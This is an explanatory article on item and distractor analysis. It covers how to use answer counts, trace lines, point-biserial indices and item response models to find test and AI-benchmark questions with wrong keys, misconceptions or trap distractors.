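# Item and distractor analysis for finding questions that most respondents get wrong

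## How a majority can be wrong, and what item statistics measure

Item analysis uses people's answers to a test to study its questions. Teachers and testing services have long used it to find questions with a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or a misleading option. AI researchers now apply the same statistics to benchmarks, the question sets they use to compare AI models. The statistics can also help when people or other models grade AI outputs without an answer key. The aim is to find the few questions, out of perhaps thousands, where the recorded or popular answer is probably wrong, and send them to a specialist.

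Most people can give the same wrong answer to a question, as an example from the Force Concept Inventory shows. The inventory is a 30-question multiple-choice test of elementary mechanics that requires no calculation. Its fourth question asks how the forces that a truck and a small car exert on each other in a collision compare. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, but according to *Observations on teaching first-year physics*, the typical answer is that the truck exerts more force.

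Maries and Singh (2013), in *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants*, tabulated how often University of Pittsburgh students chose each option. Before an algebra-based physics course, 73% of 601 students chose option A, that the truck exerts the greater force, and 26% chose option E, that the forces are equal. In the calculus-based course, whose 364 students did better on the test as a whole, 59% chose A and 39% chose E. Teaching helped, and at the end of the algebra-based course 39% chose A and 60% chose E, though this group was larger (899 students) and so not simply the same people.

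Suppose someone who knows no physics tries to settle the question by a vote among the untaught algebra students. A student picked at random has a 73% chance of favouring A. The chance that a majority favours A is about 82% with three students, 95% with eleven, and nearly certain with 101. The standard error on A's share is about 4 percentage points with 100 students and under half a point with 10,000. Adding students therefore gives a more precise estimate of how common the misconception is, but it doesn't help determine which force is larger.

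### Independent mistakes and shared ones

The usual case for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If each voter on a yes-or-no question is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, then a larger group is more often right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. By the same arithmetic as above, if eleven voters are each right 73% of the time, their majority is right 95% of the time. When voters lean toward the wrong answer, as they do on the truck question, a larger group is more often wrong.

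Some mistakes average out. Students who misread a line or tick the wrong box could land on any option, so their errors scatter. Errors caused by a shared belief, such as the belief that heavier things push harder, do not scatter. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* points out that independence can therefore fail even among voters who never speak to each other. Its example is the economic advisers of 2007, who shared theoretical assumptions and were looking at the same apparently safe bank balance sheets. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* makes a related point about courtrooms: adding jurors can improve the reading of the evidence but cannot make up for evidence that misleads.

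A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a paper on combining the answers of large language models, puts a size on the loss. Take N voters, each right with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between two voters' being right. The variance of the share of voters who are right is then

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

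When ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, but when ρ is positive, it levels off at p(1−p)ρ. With ρ = 0.3 and 100 voters, the bracket comes to 30.7, so the average of their votes varies about as much as the average of three independent votes. A long series of questions will therefore include some that nearly everyone gets right and others that nearly everyone gets wrong.

The shared cause of a majority's error can be a true but incomplete belief. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports that most people who were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania said yes. They probably knew that Philadelphia is a large, historically important city in the state, while the minority who said no probably also knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Each yes vote therefore counted the same evidence again. Weighting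 the votes by confidence did not help, since the two sides were about equally sure of themselves. Art professionals in the same study put twentieth-century works into price bands. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority of the panel was right only 10% of the time. It is sensible to assume that an unfamiliar work is cheap, because most are, but the majority vote counted that assumption once per member.

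AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. Those models are now old, but Kim and colleagues infer from the link with accuracy that newer models may be converging in their answers, even where they differ on the surface.

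In these figures, "wrong" means "different from the recorded answer", and some recorded answers are mistaken, including some in MMLU. Some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured is therefore probably agreement on the correct answer. A shared misconception and a wrong answer key can both produce many identical "errors", and counting votes cannot distinguish them.

### The terms

Test makers have terms for this, and the table applies them mostly to the truck question. The discrimination numbers come from a worked example in *Item Statistics and Analysis*, a Brigham Young University textbook chapter.

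| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One question on a test or benchmark, or one AI output that graders judge | The truck question; a chatbot's reply to a patient |
| Option | One of the answers that an item offers | "The truck exerts the greater force" |
| Key | The answer that the test's makers recorded as correct, rightly or wrongly | Option E, equal forces |
| Distractor | Any option other than the key | Option A |
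| Respondent | A person or AI model that answers items | One of the 601 students |
| Grader | A respondent who judges AI outputs | A doctor who marks the chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe |
| Rest score | A respondent's score on all items except the one under examination | 11, for a student with 12 right answers including the truck question |
| Difficulty (p) | The share of respondents who choose the key | 0.26 before the algebra-based course, 0.60 after it |
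| Discrimination | How strongly success on an item rises with ability | 42 of the top 50 students and 35 of the bottom 50 choose the key: 0.84 − 0.70 = 0.14 |

A low difficulty value, p, means a hard item. The rest score leaves out the item being analysed, which would otherwise count towards its own total. A student who gets the truck question right has a higher total partly because of that answer, which makes the item look a little better than it is.

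An item's difficulty alone cannot show whether the item is sound. BYU notes that an item nobody gets right may cover something the students never learned, or may have a flaw that leads them to the wrong option.

### The response matrix

All the statistics start from one table, which Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) call the response matrix in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. It has a row for each AI model and a column for each question, and each cell holds a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Their method needs only this table, but an analyst should also keep the options respondents chose, as a small invented example shows. In it, six respondents, listed from strongest to weakest, answer five items, and each cell holds the option chosen.

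| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Key** | B | D | A | C | B |
| R1 | B | D | A | C | D |
| R2 | B | D | A | C | D |
| R3 | B | D | C | A | D |
| R4 | B | A | C | B | D |
| R5 | C | D | C | D | B |
| R6 | A | B | C | B | B |

Q3, Q4 and Q5 have the same difficulty, since two respondents in six chose the key on each. If the cells held only ones and zeros, the columns for Q3 and Q4 would also be identical, with the top two respondents right and the other four wrong. The letters show that these are different situations. On Q4 the four who missed scattered over three distractors, which is what guessing on a hard item looks like. On Q3 all four chose C, so something drew them there. Someone who has stored only right and wrong can never recover that difference. (Six rows keep the example readable; BYU gives 100 to 200 respondents as the minimum that people often cite for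 real work.)

The table also contains the three signals that matter for finding suspect items.

One is an attractive distractor, a wrong option that draws more respondents than the key does. Q3 and Q5 both have one. Kehoe (1995), in *Basic Item Analysis for Multiple-Choice Tests*, a short guide for teachers, advises suspicion of any item on which a single distractor draws more respondents than every other option. He adds that an item does not necessarily need changing just because a majority misses it. Counting how many respondents chose each option is a much better way to find such distractors than relying on experience. When Maries and Singh asked 30 physics instructors to name the most popular wrong answer to each question, 97% named it correctly for the truck question. But on a question about a chair at rest on a floor, 45% predicted that students would say no forces act on the chair,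 and only 1% of students said so after the course.

Another signal is negative discrimination, which means that success falls as ability rises. On Q5, the two respondents who chose the key have rest scores of 1 and 0, while the four who chose D have 4, 4, 2 and 1. When the strongest respondents avoid the key, the key may be wrong. On Q3, stronger respondents chose the key more often. The same seems true of the truck question, where 39% of the stronger group chose the key against 26% of the weaker group, though the two courses allow only a rough comparison. The truck question has a sound key and a very attractive distractor.

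The remaining signal is a split between strong respondents and typical ones. On Q3, the typical answer is C, but the two strongest respondents chose A. An analyst can see this split without an answer key if there is some other way to identify the strong respondents.

### Checking a key, and checking a majority

Which signal is useful depends on whether an answer key exists. A benchmark has one, so the task is to check whether it is right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) compares whether an item's pattern of answers fits better with stronger models being correct more often or less often. If it fits better with less often, someone should recheck the key. Invalid questions can greatly change a single model's ranking. Truong and colleagues report that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, are invalid. DeepSeek-R1, a model built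 for step-by-step reasoning, ranked third from the bottom before revision and second from the top after it.

An AI output that graders judge usually has no answer key. If most graders mark a summary as accurate, that verdict is recorded and then used as the key. Looking for an attractive distractor can't show whether the majority was right, because the recorded verdict is always the most popular one. Negative discrimination is also unreliable if a grader's ability is measured only by agreement with the majority, because R1 and R2 then lose a mark on Q3 for the answer that sets them apart. The remaining evidence is a split between strong graders and typical ones, with ability measured on something other than the votes under examination, such as items whose answers have been established independently.

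Using AI models as graders does not solve this problem. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and scored the other models against them. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the wrong answers they shared as correct, and it underrated models more accurate than itself. A panel of such judges would agree most where they make the same errors.

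In both jobs, specialists use the statistics to choose which items to read, not to settle which answer is correct. UT Austin's *Interpreting Test Results*, a guide for instructors, explains that ability in these calculations usually means the score on the same test, so the results measure whether the items agree with each other, and judging an item's validity requires an outside criterion. A sound item can also have poor statistics. Truong and colleagues show that correlations between items can turn negative when the items draw on different skills, so the best problem-solvers in a mechanics test might get a sound question about the history of physics wrong. A specialist who read the truck question because of its popular distractor would see that equal forces is correct and leave the key unchanged, although nearly three in four of the untaught algebra students had chosen another answer.

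## Tabulating the options to find a wrong answer that attracts most respondents

A shared misconception and a wrong answer key can produce the same overall counts, so an analyst splits the respondents by ability and counts how many in each group chose each option.

### Building the table

Take a test of 40 four-option questions that 300 people answer. For each question the analyst does the following:

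1. Give every respondent a rest score, the number of right answers on the other 39 questions.
2. Sort the respondents by rest score and cut the list into a bottom, a middle and a top third of 100 people each.
3. Count how many people in each third chose A, B, C and D, and how many left the question blank.
4. Compare the key's three counts with those of each distractor.

The thirds shift a little from question to question because each rest score leaves out a different item. Leaving the item out matters most when the test is short, as the Australian Council for Educational Research notes, and when the key is wrong. If the item were included, a wrong key would add an undeserved point to the score of everyone who chose it, making them look stronger than they are.

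Some responses need attention before the count. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek (2020), in *A Practical Comparison of Selected Methods of Evaluating Multiple-Choice Options*, analysed a pilot of English-language questions and excluded any test-taker who gave the same letter for more than 80% of the answers. People who choose "none of the above" agree that the other options are wrong but may disagree about what is right, so Richardson, Smith and Walter (2021), in *Replicating analyses of item response curves*, do not treat the students who chose it on a mechanics test as a coherent group.

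The next table shows five invented items, each with a known cause for its counts. The recorded key is B for all five. Each cell gives the number of people who chose that option in the bottom, middle and top thirds, with 100 people in each third.

| Item | B (recorded key) | C | A and D together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 30 / 55 / 85 | 30 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 25 / 10 |
| Misconception (B is right, C is a common false belief) | 10 / 20 / 60 | 60 / 65 / 30 | 30 / 15 / 10 |
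| Miskeyed (C is right) | 30 / 20 / 5 | 30 / 55 / 85 | 40 / 25 / 10 |
| Trap (B is right, C fools strong respondents) | 30 / 25 / 15 | 30 / 50 / 70 | 40 / 25 / 15 |
| Two defensible answers (B and C) | 20 / 35 / 45 | 20 / 35 / 45 | 60 / 30 / 10 |

Three numbers summarise each option. The first is its share, the number of people who chose it divided by the 300 respondents. For the key, this share is the difficulty p. The second is the top-minus-bottom difference, the share of the top third who chose the option minus the share of the bottom third who did. The third is the mean rest score of the people who chose it. On the misconception item, 10 people in the bottom third, 20 in the middle third and 60 in the top third chose B. If the thirds have mean rest scores of 12, 20 and 28, the mean for B is (10 × 12 + 20 × 20 + 60 × 28) / 90 = 24.4. This calculation gives everyone in a third that third's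 mean score, but with real data the analyst would use the actual scores.

| Item | B: share (p) | B: top minus bottom | B: mean rest score | C: share | C: top minus bottom | C: mean rest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.57 | +0.55 | 22.6 | 0.18 | −0.25 | 16.4 |
| Misconception | 0.30 | +0.50 | 24.4 | 0.52 | −0.30 | 18.5 |
| Miskeyed | 0.18 | −0.25 | 16.4 | 0.57 | +0.55 | 22.6 |
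| Trap | 0.23 | −0.15 | 18.3 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 22.1 |
| Two defensible answers | 0.33 | +0.25 | 22.0 | 0.33 | +0.25 | 22.0 |

### Which cases the counts can separate

On the misconception item, a majority of respondents (155 of 300) chose the wrong answer, C. Yet the key's top-minus-bottom difference is +0.50, nearly as good as the healthy item's +0.55, and the people who chose B have the highest mean score in the table. Someone who checks only how well the key discriminates would pass this item without noticing that most respondents choose the same wrong answer. That may be fine for a test maker, since the item still separates high scorers from low scorers, but anyone who plans to treat the most popular answer as correct needs to know about it.

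Most respondents also chose C on the miskeyed item, but here the majority came from the strong respondents, with 85 of the top 100 choosing C and only 5 choosing the key. Kehoe advises suspecting an item whose most popular option is a distractor, especially if choosing that distractor goes with a high total score. The miskeyed item meets both conditions, while the misconception item meets only the first.

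So does the trap item. Traps arise when stronger respondents know a rule and apply it to a case where it does not hold, while weaker ones have never heard of the rule and guess. The table for such an item has the same shape as the table for a miskeyed one: a falling key, a rising distractor, and a higher mean score among those who chose the distractor. C's difference is +0.40 in one row and +0.55 in the other, but that gap is no help, because a hard question with a wrong key could easily show +0.40 as well. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek give an illustration in which 70%, 35% and 20% of the low, middle and high groups chose the key, while 30%, 60% and 80% chose a distractor. They say only that someone *may* have keyed the item by mistake, and the caution is right. An expert has to work the question to find out. (Real traps come up in the section on false alarms.)

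The item with two defensible answers is the easiest to overlook. More strong respondents than weak ones choose its key, and a difference of +0.25 looks respectable. But option C follows the same pattern as the key, which reveals the problem. Half the people who know the material lose a point for choosing an answer that an expert would accept.

Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek reject an item if a third or more of the high scorers chose any one distractor, a rule that sorts these five rows well. Their high group is the top 27%, but the rule carries over to the top third. In the table, C draws 85, 70 and 45 of the top hundred on the miskeyed, trap and two-answer items, so all three fail. It draws 5 on the healthy item and 30 on the misconception item, so both pass. If a few more of the top hundred had chosen C on the misconception item, it would have gone to review, which would have taken some of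 a specialist's time but done no other harm.

### Trace lines

A trace line is a row of the first table drawn as a graph. The score groups run from weakest to strongest along the bottom, and the line shows the share of each group that chose one option. The line for a good key rises from left to right, while the line for a textbook distractor falls.

Drawing more than two groups matters, because a top-minus-bottom difference leaves out the middle. C on the misconception item goes 60, 65, 30. Its difference of −0.30 is about the same as that of the healthy item's C, which goes 30, 20, 5, but the two lines have different shapes. One distractor attracts weak respondents and steadily loses them. The other holds on to respondents until somewhere in the top third. (The rise from 60 to 65 is small enough that chance could produce it with 100 people in a group, and the next section deals with noise.)

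The lines also show where the majority switches from the misconception to the key. On the misconception item, C leads B by 45 percentage points at a rest score of 20, the middle third's average, and trails it by 30 at a rest score of 28. A straight line between these two points crosses zero at about 25. Most respondents below that score favour the misconception and most above it favour the key, so whether most respondents get the item wrong depends partly on who took the test.

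A person has to interpret the graphs, however, and a benchmark may have thousands of items. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek point out that this prevents software from selecting items on its own, and that many trace lines are borderline. They suggest using trace lines for small sets or for a first impression, and a numerical index for sorting a large set.

### One number for each distractor

The usual index is the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the two variables takes only the values 0 and 1. For a distractor, the analyst writes 1 for each person who chose it and 0 for everyone else, and correlates that column with the test scores. If M is the mean score of all respondents, S the standard deviation of their scores, M_D the mean of those who chose the distractor and P_D their share, then

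$$r_D = \frac{M_D - M}{S}\sqrt{\frac{P_D}{1-P_D}}.$$

A negative value means that weaker people choose the distractor, as they should.

Attali and Fraenkel (2000), in *The point-biserial as a discrimination index for distractors in multiple-choice items*, argue that this use of the coefficient is theoretically wrong and may lead test makers to reject sound items. The coefficient compares respondents who chose a distractor with everyone else, including those who chose other wrong answers. On a hard item with one sophisticated distractor and two silly ones, the people who chose the sophisticated one may well be stronger than the average respondent but weaker than those who answered correctly. The ordinary coefficient would then be positive, and the distractor would look faulty.

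Their alternative keeps only the people who chose the distractor or the key:

$$r_{DC} = \frac{M_D - M_{DC}}{S_{DC}}\sqrt{\frac{P_D}{P_C}}$$

Here M_DC and S_DC are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that combined group, and P_C is the share of all respondents who chose the key. On the misconception item, M_D is 18.45, M_DC is 20.65, S_DC is 6.43, P_D is 0.52 and P_C is 0.30, which gives −0.45. Applying both formulas to option C in each row, again with everyone in a third at that third's average, gives:

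| Item | C against everyone else | C against the key (Attali and Fraenkel) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Misconception | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Miskeyed | +0.45 | +0.42 |
| Trap | +0.33 | +0.28 |
| Two defensible answers | +0.22 | 0.00 |

(Real coefficients would lie nearer zero, because scores also vary within each third.)

The zero in the last row means that the people who chose C are exactly as strong as the people who chose B. The ordinary coefficient of +0.22 mostly reflects that both groups outscored the people who chose A or D. Attali and Fraenkel's version is also useful for finding wrong keys, because exchanging the key and the distractor changes the coefficient's sign but not its size. It compares the two groups directly, and a positive value means that the people who chose the distractor are the stronger group, whichever option was recorded as correct. Like the table,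 it can't distinguish a miskeyed item from a trap item, since both give clearly positive values.

### How often real distractors look suspicious

The two versions disagree often enough on real exams to matter. Testa, Toscano and Rosato (2018), in *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, computed both for 635 distractors from a statistics exam for psychology students at the University of Turin. The ordinary coefficient was negative for 561 of them, and Attali and Fraenkel's for 605. An analyst who reviews every distractor without a negative value would therefore review 74 using the ordinary coefficient and 30 using Attali and Fraenkel's. One example distractor in the paper, chosen by 12% of students, has a coefficient of +0.05 when those students are compared with everyone else and −0.15 when they are compared with students who chose the key. It attracts students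 from the middle of the class, as a good misconception distractor should.

Even so, the sign of a coefficient alone flags too many items for a team to review. In *Examination of the Quality of Multiple-choice Items on Classroom Tests*, DiBattista and Kurzawa (2011) analyzed 1,198 items from sixteen tests at a Canadian university. They split the students into quarters by total score and correlated each distractor's popularity with the quarter number. Of 3,819 distractors, 11.0% drew stronger students more often and a further 5.5% had a correlation of exactly zero. Of the 973 items with four options, 380 (39%) had at least one such distractor, while only about 4% of all the items had a key with negative discrimination.

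Going by DiBattista and Kurzawa's percentages, more than half of the distractors with a zero or positive correlation also attracted fewer than 5% of students, and with so few people the sign may be due to chance. Adding Kehoe's condition, that the distractor should also be the most popular option, would shorten the list considerably. The correlation is still informative about the item as a whole. In four-option items with no zero or positive distractor correlations, the key's average discrimination was above 0.30. It fell sharply with one such distractor and was close to zero with two or more. Distractors that hardly anyone chose reduced discrimination far less.

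Some of that link is arithmetic, though. When strong students choose a distractor, fewer of them are left to choose the key, so the key's discrimination falls. The finding shows which faults matter to a test, but not that the distractors were correct answers.

Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek ran the broadest comparison of the methods, on 910 three-option items that they had piloted for a test of English for teenagers. Seven groups of over 400 students, 2,888 in all, each answered 130 of the items. Each item had to meet six criteria, and the researchers counted how many items each criterion alone rejected. One criterion used a chi-square test, which checks whether an option's counts across five score groups differ from an even spread by more than chance would explain.

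| Criterion | Items rejected by this alone, all six in use | Items rejected by this alone, without chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| Key's point-biserial is at least 0.30 | 11 | 100 |
| Each distractor's Attali–Fraenkel coefficient is below −0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Chi-square test is significant for every option | 248 | – |
| Those who chose the key average over 5 points more than those who chose any distractor, with a significant correlation | 0 | 3 |
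| Each distractor draws at least 10% of the bottom 27% | 10 | 30 |
| No distractor draws a third or more of the top 27% | 4 | 19 |

The six criteria together rejected 574 of the 910 items. The chi-square test was by far the strictest, and the researchers dropped it after examining the items it rejected. One distractor attracted 26, 24, 22, 16 and 14 students across the five groups, from weakest to strongest. Stronger students chose it less often, as they should, and its Attali–Fraenkel coefficient was −0.31, but the chi-square test could not distinguish this decline from a flat line. The comparison of mean scores was redundant because it rejected 139 items and the Attali–Fraenkel criterion rejected 133, with 129 items rejected by both. The final set of criteria kept the Attali–Fraenkel criterion, tightened to −0.15, and rejected 345 items.

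Most of this concerns picking good items rather than finding wrong keys. The counts measure how strict each method is, but not how many of the rejected items had a key that an expert would overturn. The 19 items that failed only because a distractor was too popular among the best students are the most interesting for finding majority errors. On those items the key discriminated well, and the students who chose it were clearly stronger than those who chose the distractor, so the items resemble the misconception item more than the miskeyed one. A check on the key's discrimination alone would have passed them all.

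### Modelling all the options at once

The table and the indices take the test score as given. Bock's nominal response model, published in 1972, belongs to item response theory and estimates ability together with the behaviour of every option. In its basic form, the probability that a person of ability θ chooses option k is

$$P(k\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{a_k\theta+c_k}}{\sum_h e^{a_h\theta+c_h}},$$

where the sum runs over all the options of the item. The number c_k reflects how popular the option is in general, and the slope a_k how its appeal changes with ability.

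Under the formula, the odds of choosing B over C are e raised to the power (a_B − a_C)θ + (c_B − c_C), so they rise with ability if B has the larger slope and fall if C does. The ratio of B to C in the invented table approximates these odds. On the misconception item it is 10 to 60 in the bottom third, 20 to 65 in the middle and 60 to 30 at the top, so it rises from 0.17 to 2. It falls from 1 to 0.06 on the miskeyed item and from 1 to 0.21 on the trap item. On the item with two defensible answers it is 1 throughout, which means equal slopes.

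The formula doesn't use the answer key. Once the analyst has determined which end of the scale represents high ability, usually from the rest of the test, the option with the largest slope is the one the most able respondents choose. If the key lists a different option, the item needs review. Like every other method here, the model can identify what strong respondents believe but not whether they are correct.

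The model also explains why a misconception might be most popular at middle ability levels. An option gains popularity with ability as long as its slope is larger than the average slope of the options people are choosing at that level. That average rises with ability, as people move to options with steeper slopes. So an option with an in-between slope gains at first, levels off when the average reaches its slope, and then declines. Each option can have at most one such peak, and the option with the largest slope never declines.

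A key that dips before it rises is therefore impossible in the basic model if strong respondents all end up on it. Sadler (1998), in *Psychometric Models of Student Conceptions in Science*, used a version that allows the dip by adding an unseen "don't know" group:

$$P(k\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{z_k}+d_k e^{z_0}}{\sum_{h=0}^{m} e^{z_h}},\qquad z_k=a_k\theta+c_k$$

The index 0 stands for "don't know", m is the number of options, and d_k is the share of the don't-know group that chooses option k. People of very low ability mostly guess, and some of them choose the key by chance. As they learn a little, they stop guessing and adopt a popular wrong idea, so fewer of them choose the key until they learn more.

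Estimating these parameters takes a lot of data. Richardson and colleagues cite a rule of at least ten respondents per parameter, which comes to 3,000 students for the Force Concept Inventory's 30 questions. An analyst with 300 respondents is better off using the table.

### Whether a misconception peaks at middling ability

If the share of respondents choosing a distractor rises and then falls as total scores increase, the distractor will look faulty to a reader of the table who expects the share only to fall. Science teachers have gathered most of the evidence on this pattern, using tests whose distractors come from interviews with students about what they believe.

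Sadler analysed a 47-question astronomy test that 1,250 American students in grades 8 to 12 took at the start and end of a course. He added 62 university students, graduate students and professors to fix the top of the ability scale. Every question had at least one distractor that became more popular and then less popular as ability increased. On 45 questions, the probability of choosing the correct answer dipped before it rose. On the cause of night and day, for example, the probability of choosing the correct answer (the earth spins) was 0.63 at two standard deviations below average, 0.46 among middling students and 1.00 at the top. The distractor that the earth moves around the sun was most popular at 0.4 standard deviations below average.

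Respondents did worse when asked why summer is hotter than winter. Only 12% chose the key, that the sun is higher in the sky, which is less than random guessing among five options would produce. Another 45% chose the earth's changing distance from the sun, and 36% chose the northern hemisphere's changing distance from the sun. Neither distractor has a majority, but together they account for 81% of the answers and both rest on the same mistake, so a count by option can understate how many people share an error. The first distractor was most popular at an ability of −0.1 and the second at 1.2, and the probability of choosing the key did not reach one half until 1.7. Every professor and graduate student chose the key.

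According to Sadler, other researchers had seen such lines and generally took them as evidence of cheating. He thought cheating was unlikely on a test that didn't affect grades. He interpreted the lines to mean that students pass through wrong ideas on the way to right ones.

The pattern is striking, but I would not expect 47 out of 47 elsewhere, since Sadler's team wrote the distractors to be misconceptions.

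The curves are also least reliable at their left-hand ends. Sadler reports high precision for abilities between −0.9 and 2.5, a range that excludes the figure of 0.63 at −2. He had 2,562 sets of answers, which is more than his own minimum of 799, or roughly one respondent per parameter. The rule of ten respondents per parameter that Richardson and colleagues cite would require nearly 8,000. He also did not follow individual students for years, so the idea that each of them moves from one belief to the next is an inference from comparing weaker students with stronger ones.

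Evidence from mechanics tests supports the same conclusion without needing the "don't know" group. Richardson and colleagues analyzed answers that 6,584 American students gave to the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, a relative of the Force Concept Inventory, before instruction. They used item response curves, which Morris and colleagues had introduced as a simpler form of item response theory. These curves are trace lines for every option, plotted against the total score, and can be made in a spreadsheet. On question 17, the most common wrong answer fits the belief that the force on an object is proportional to its velocity. The curve for that answer peaked at intermediate scores.

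*Polarising questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2021) lists six questions (5, 11, 13, 18, 29 and 30) on which answers split between the correct answer and one partially correct option. Among first-year students at the University of Johannesburg, one popular wrong answer included a force in the direction of motion. Such a split shows that one wrong idea dominates, but not the ability levels of the students who hold it.

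The most popular wrong answer is sometimes typical of weaker students rather than middling ones. *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory* (2019) applied Bock's model to the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation and ranked the wrong answers, roughly by the ability at which each was most popular. Question 8 concerns a toy car rolling up a ramp and slowing down. The net force on it is constant and points down the ramp. The most common wrong answer, a decreasing force up the ramp, ranked below four less popular ones and above only one. Each of those four got either the direction of the force or its constancy right, while the most common one got both wrong.

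A hump is common on tests written around misconceptions, but its position varies between questions, both on the score scale and relative to the people who took the test. On the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, a large majority of the students scored below 40%. A distractor that peaks at middling scores on that test may peak above the scores of most of the class, in which case a table that splits the class into thirds by score would show little except the rise toward the peak.

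The popularity of a wrong answer also varies between populations. In the earlier study that Richardson and colleagues set out to replicate, American students who missed a question about a truck and a car colliding at the same speed tended to reason that the heavier vehicle pushes harder. When a moving car hit a stationary truck, those who answered incorrectly tended to reason instead that the moving vehicle pushes harder. Japanese students were much more likely to answer most of the collision questions correctly.

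Sadler's seasons question shows how this can cause a sound item to be flagged. Before the course, the average ability in his school grades ranged from about −0.1 to 0.4. Over that range, the share of students choosing the hemisphere distractor rose with ability, and the share choosing the key fell. A table of those students alone could therefore show the same pattern as the trap item, even though the key is correct. Adding 62 university respondents, under 5% of the people in the study, showed that the key's line turns upward at higher ability. An analyst who finds a rising distractor can likewise give the item to some people well above the original group's ability before asking a specialist whether the key is wrong.

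## Measuring negative discrimination and checking that it is real

An analyst can measure negative discrimination in several ways but must then rule out chance, because a sound item can easily look bad in a small sample.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the upper-lower index, which is the top-minus-bottom difference for the key. If U of the n_U respondents in the top group chose the key, and L of the n_L respondents in the bottom group did, then

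$$D=\frac{U}{n_U}-\frac{L}{n_L}.$$

You can calculate this by hand. However, the University of Washington's *Item Analysis*, a guide to the university's test-scoring software, recommends a correlation, which is more accurate because it uses all the students' answers.

That measure is the item-rest correlation, which is the previous section's point-biserial formula with the key in place of the distractor:

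$$r=\frac{M_1-M}{S}\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Here M_1 is the mean rest score of the respondents who chose the key, p is the item's difficulty, and M and S are now calculated from rest scores. The correlation is −0.26 for the invented miskeyed item in the previous section and +0.45 for the healthy one.

The last measure comes from item response theory. In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability that a respondent of ability θ answers an item correctly is

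$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

The parameter b is the ability at which a respondent has a 50% chance of choosing the keyed answer, and a is the item's discrimination. The curve's slope at b is a/4 (Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2019, *β³-IRT*), so if a is negative, the curve falls as ability rises. A rough fit to the miskeyed item gives a ≈ −0.9 on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Near b, each 0.1 increase in ability therefore lowers the chance of choosing the keyed answer by about 2 percentage points.

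The answers alone don't determine the sign of a or which end of the scale represents stronger respondents, because replacing a, θ and b with −a, −θ and −b leaves every probability in the model unchanged. Chen and colleagues resolve the same ambiguity in their variant of the model by assuming in advance that slopes are more often positive than negative, which is reasonable unless most of the keys are wrong.

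The size of a also needs care when there are few respondents. If everyone above some ability gets an item right and everyone below it gets it wrong, the best-fitting slope is infinite. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation*, fitted a related model to classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, on 60 data sets. The average slope per data set ran from −18.5 to 42.7. With a few dozen respondents the item-rest correlation is the safer measure. (Models with more parameters, which the next section takes up, also allow for lucky guesses and careless slips.)

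### Why the item must stay out of the score

Question 5 in the first section's six-person example shows the effect of including the item in the score. Success on the question has a correlation of −0.69 with the rest score but −0.47 with the total score, because the two people who chose the suspect key each gain a point in the total.

Including an item in the total score always biases its correlation with that total upward. For an item unrelated to the rest of the test, the correlation equals the item's standard deviation divided by the total's. DiBattista and Kurzawa used total scores, and their shortest test had 24 questions and a standard deviation of about 3.5 marks. A question that half the students got right has a standard deviation of 0.5, so on that test it would be expected to show a correlation of about +0.14 even if it were unrelated to the other questions. On their longest test,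 with 211 questions, the figure would be about +0.03. On a benchmark with thousands of items, leaving the item out of the total hardly changes the correlation, but it is easy to do and matters more when analysts split the benchmark into short subject tests, as they often do.

### Removing bad items and scoring again

Leaving out the item under examination does not remove the other bad items from the score. Each wrong key takes a point from people who know the answer and gives one to people who don't, which blurs the ranking that every other item's discrimination depends on. So the analyst works in rounds:

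1. Compute the item-rest correlation for every item.
2. Set aside the items whose correlations are clearly negative.
3. Rebuild everyone's score from the items that remain.
4. Recompute the correlation for every item, including those set aside, against the new scores.
5. Repeat until the list of set-aside items stops changing.

Step 4 restores a sound item if its poor result came from the other items it was scored with. The set-aside items go to a specialist and are not deleted from the benchmark at this stage.

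Items with negative discrimination can reverse a ranking. Cardoso and colleagues included two artificial classifiers, one the best possible and one the worst possible, in their analysis of "ilpd", one of their data sets, which holds the records of 583 people, 416 of them liver patients. They scored each classifier by adding up its modelled probabilities of success on the cases. With every case included, the worst possible classifier outscored the best, because a negative slope gives classifiers of low ability a high probability of success. When they kept only the cases with positive discrimination, the order was correct.

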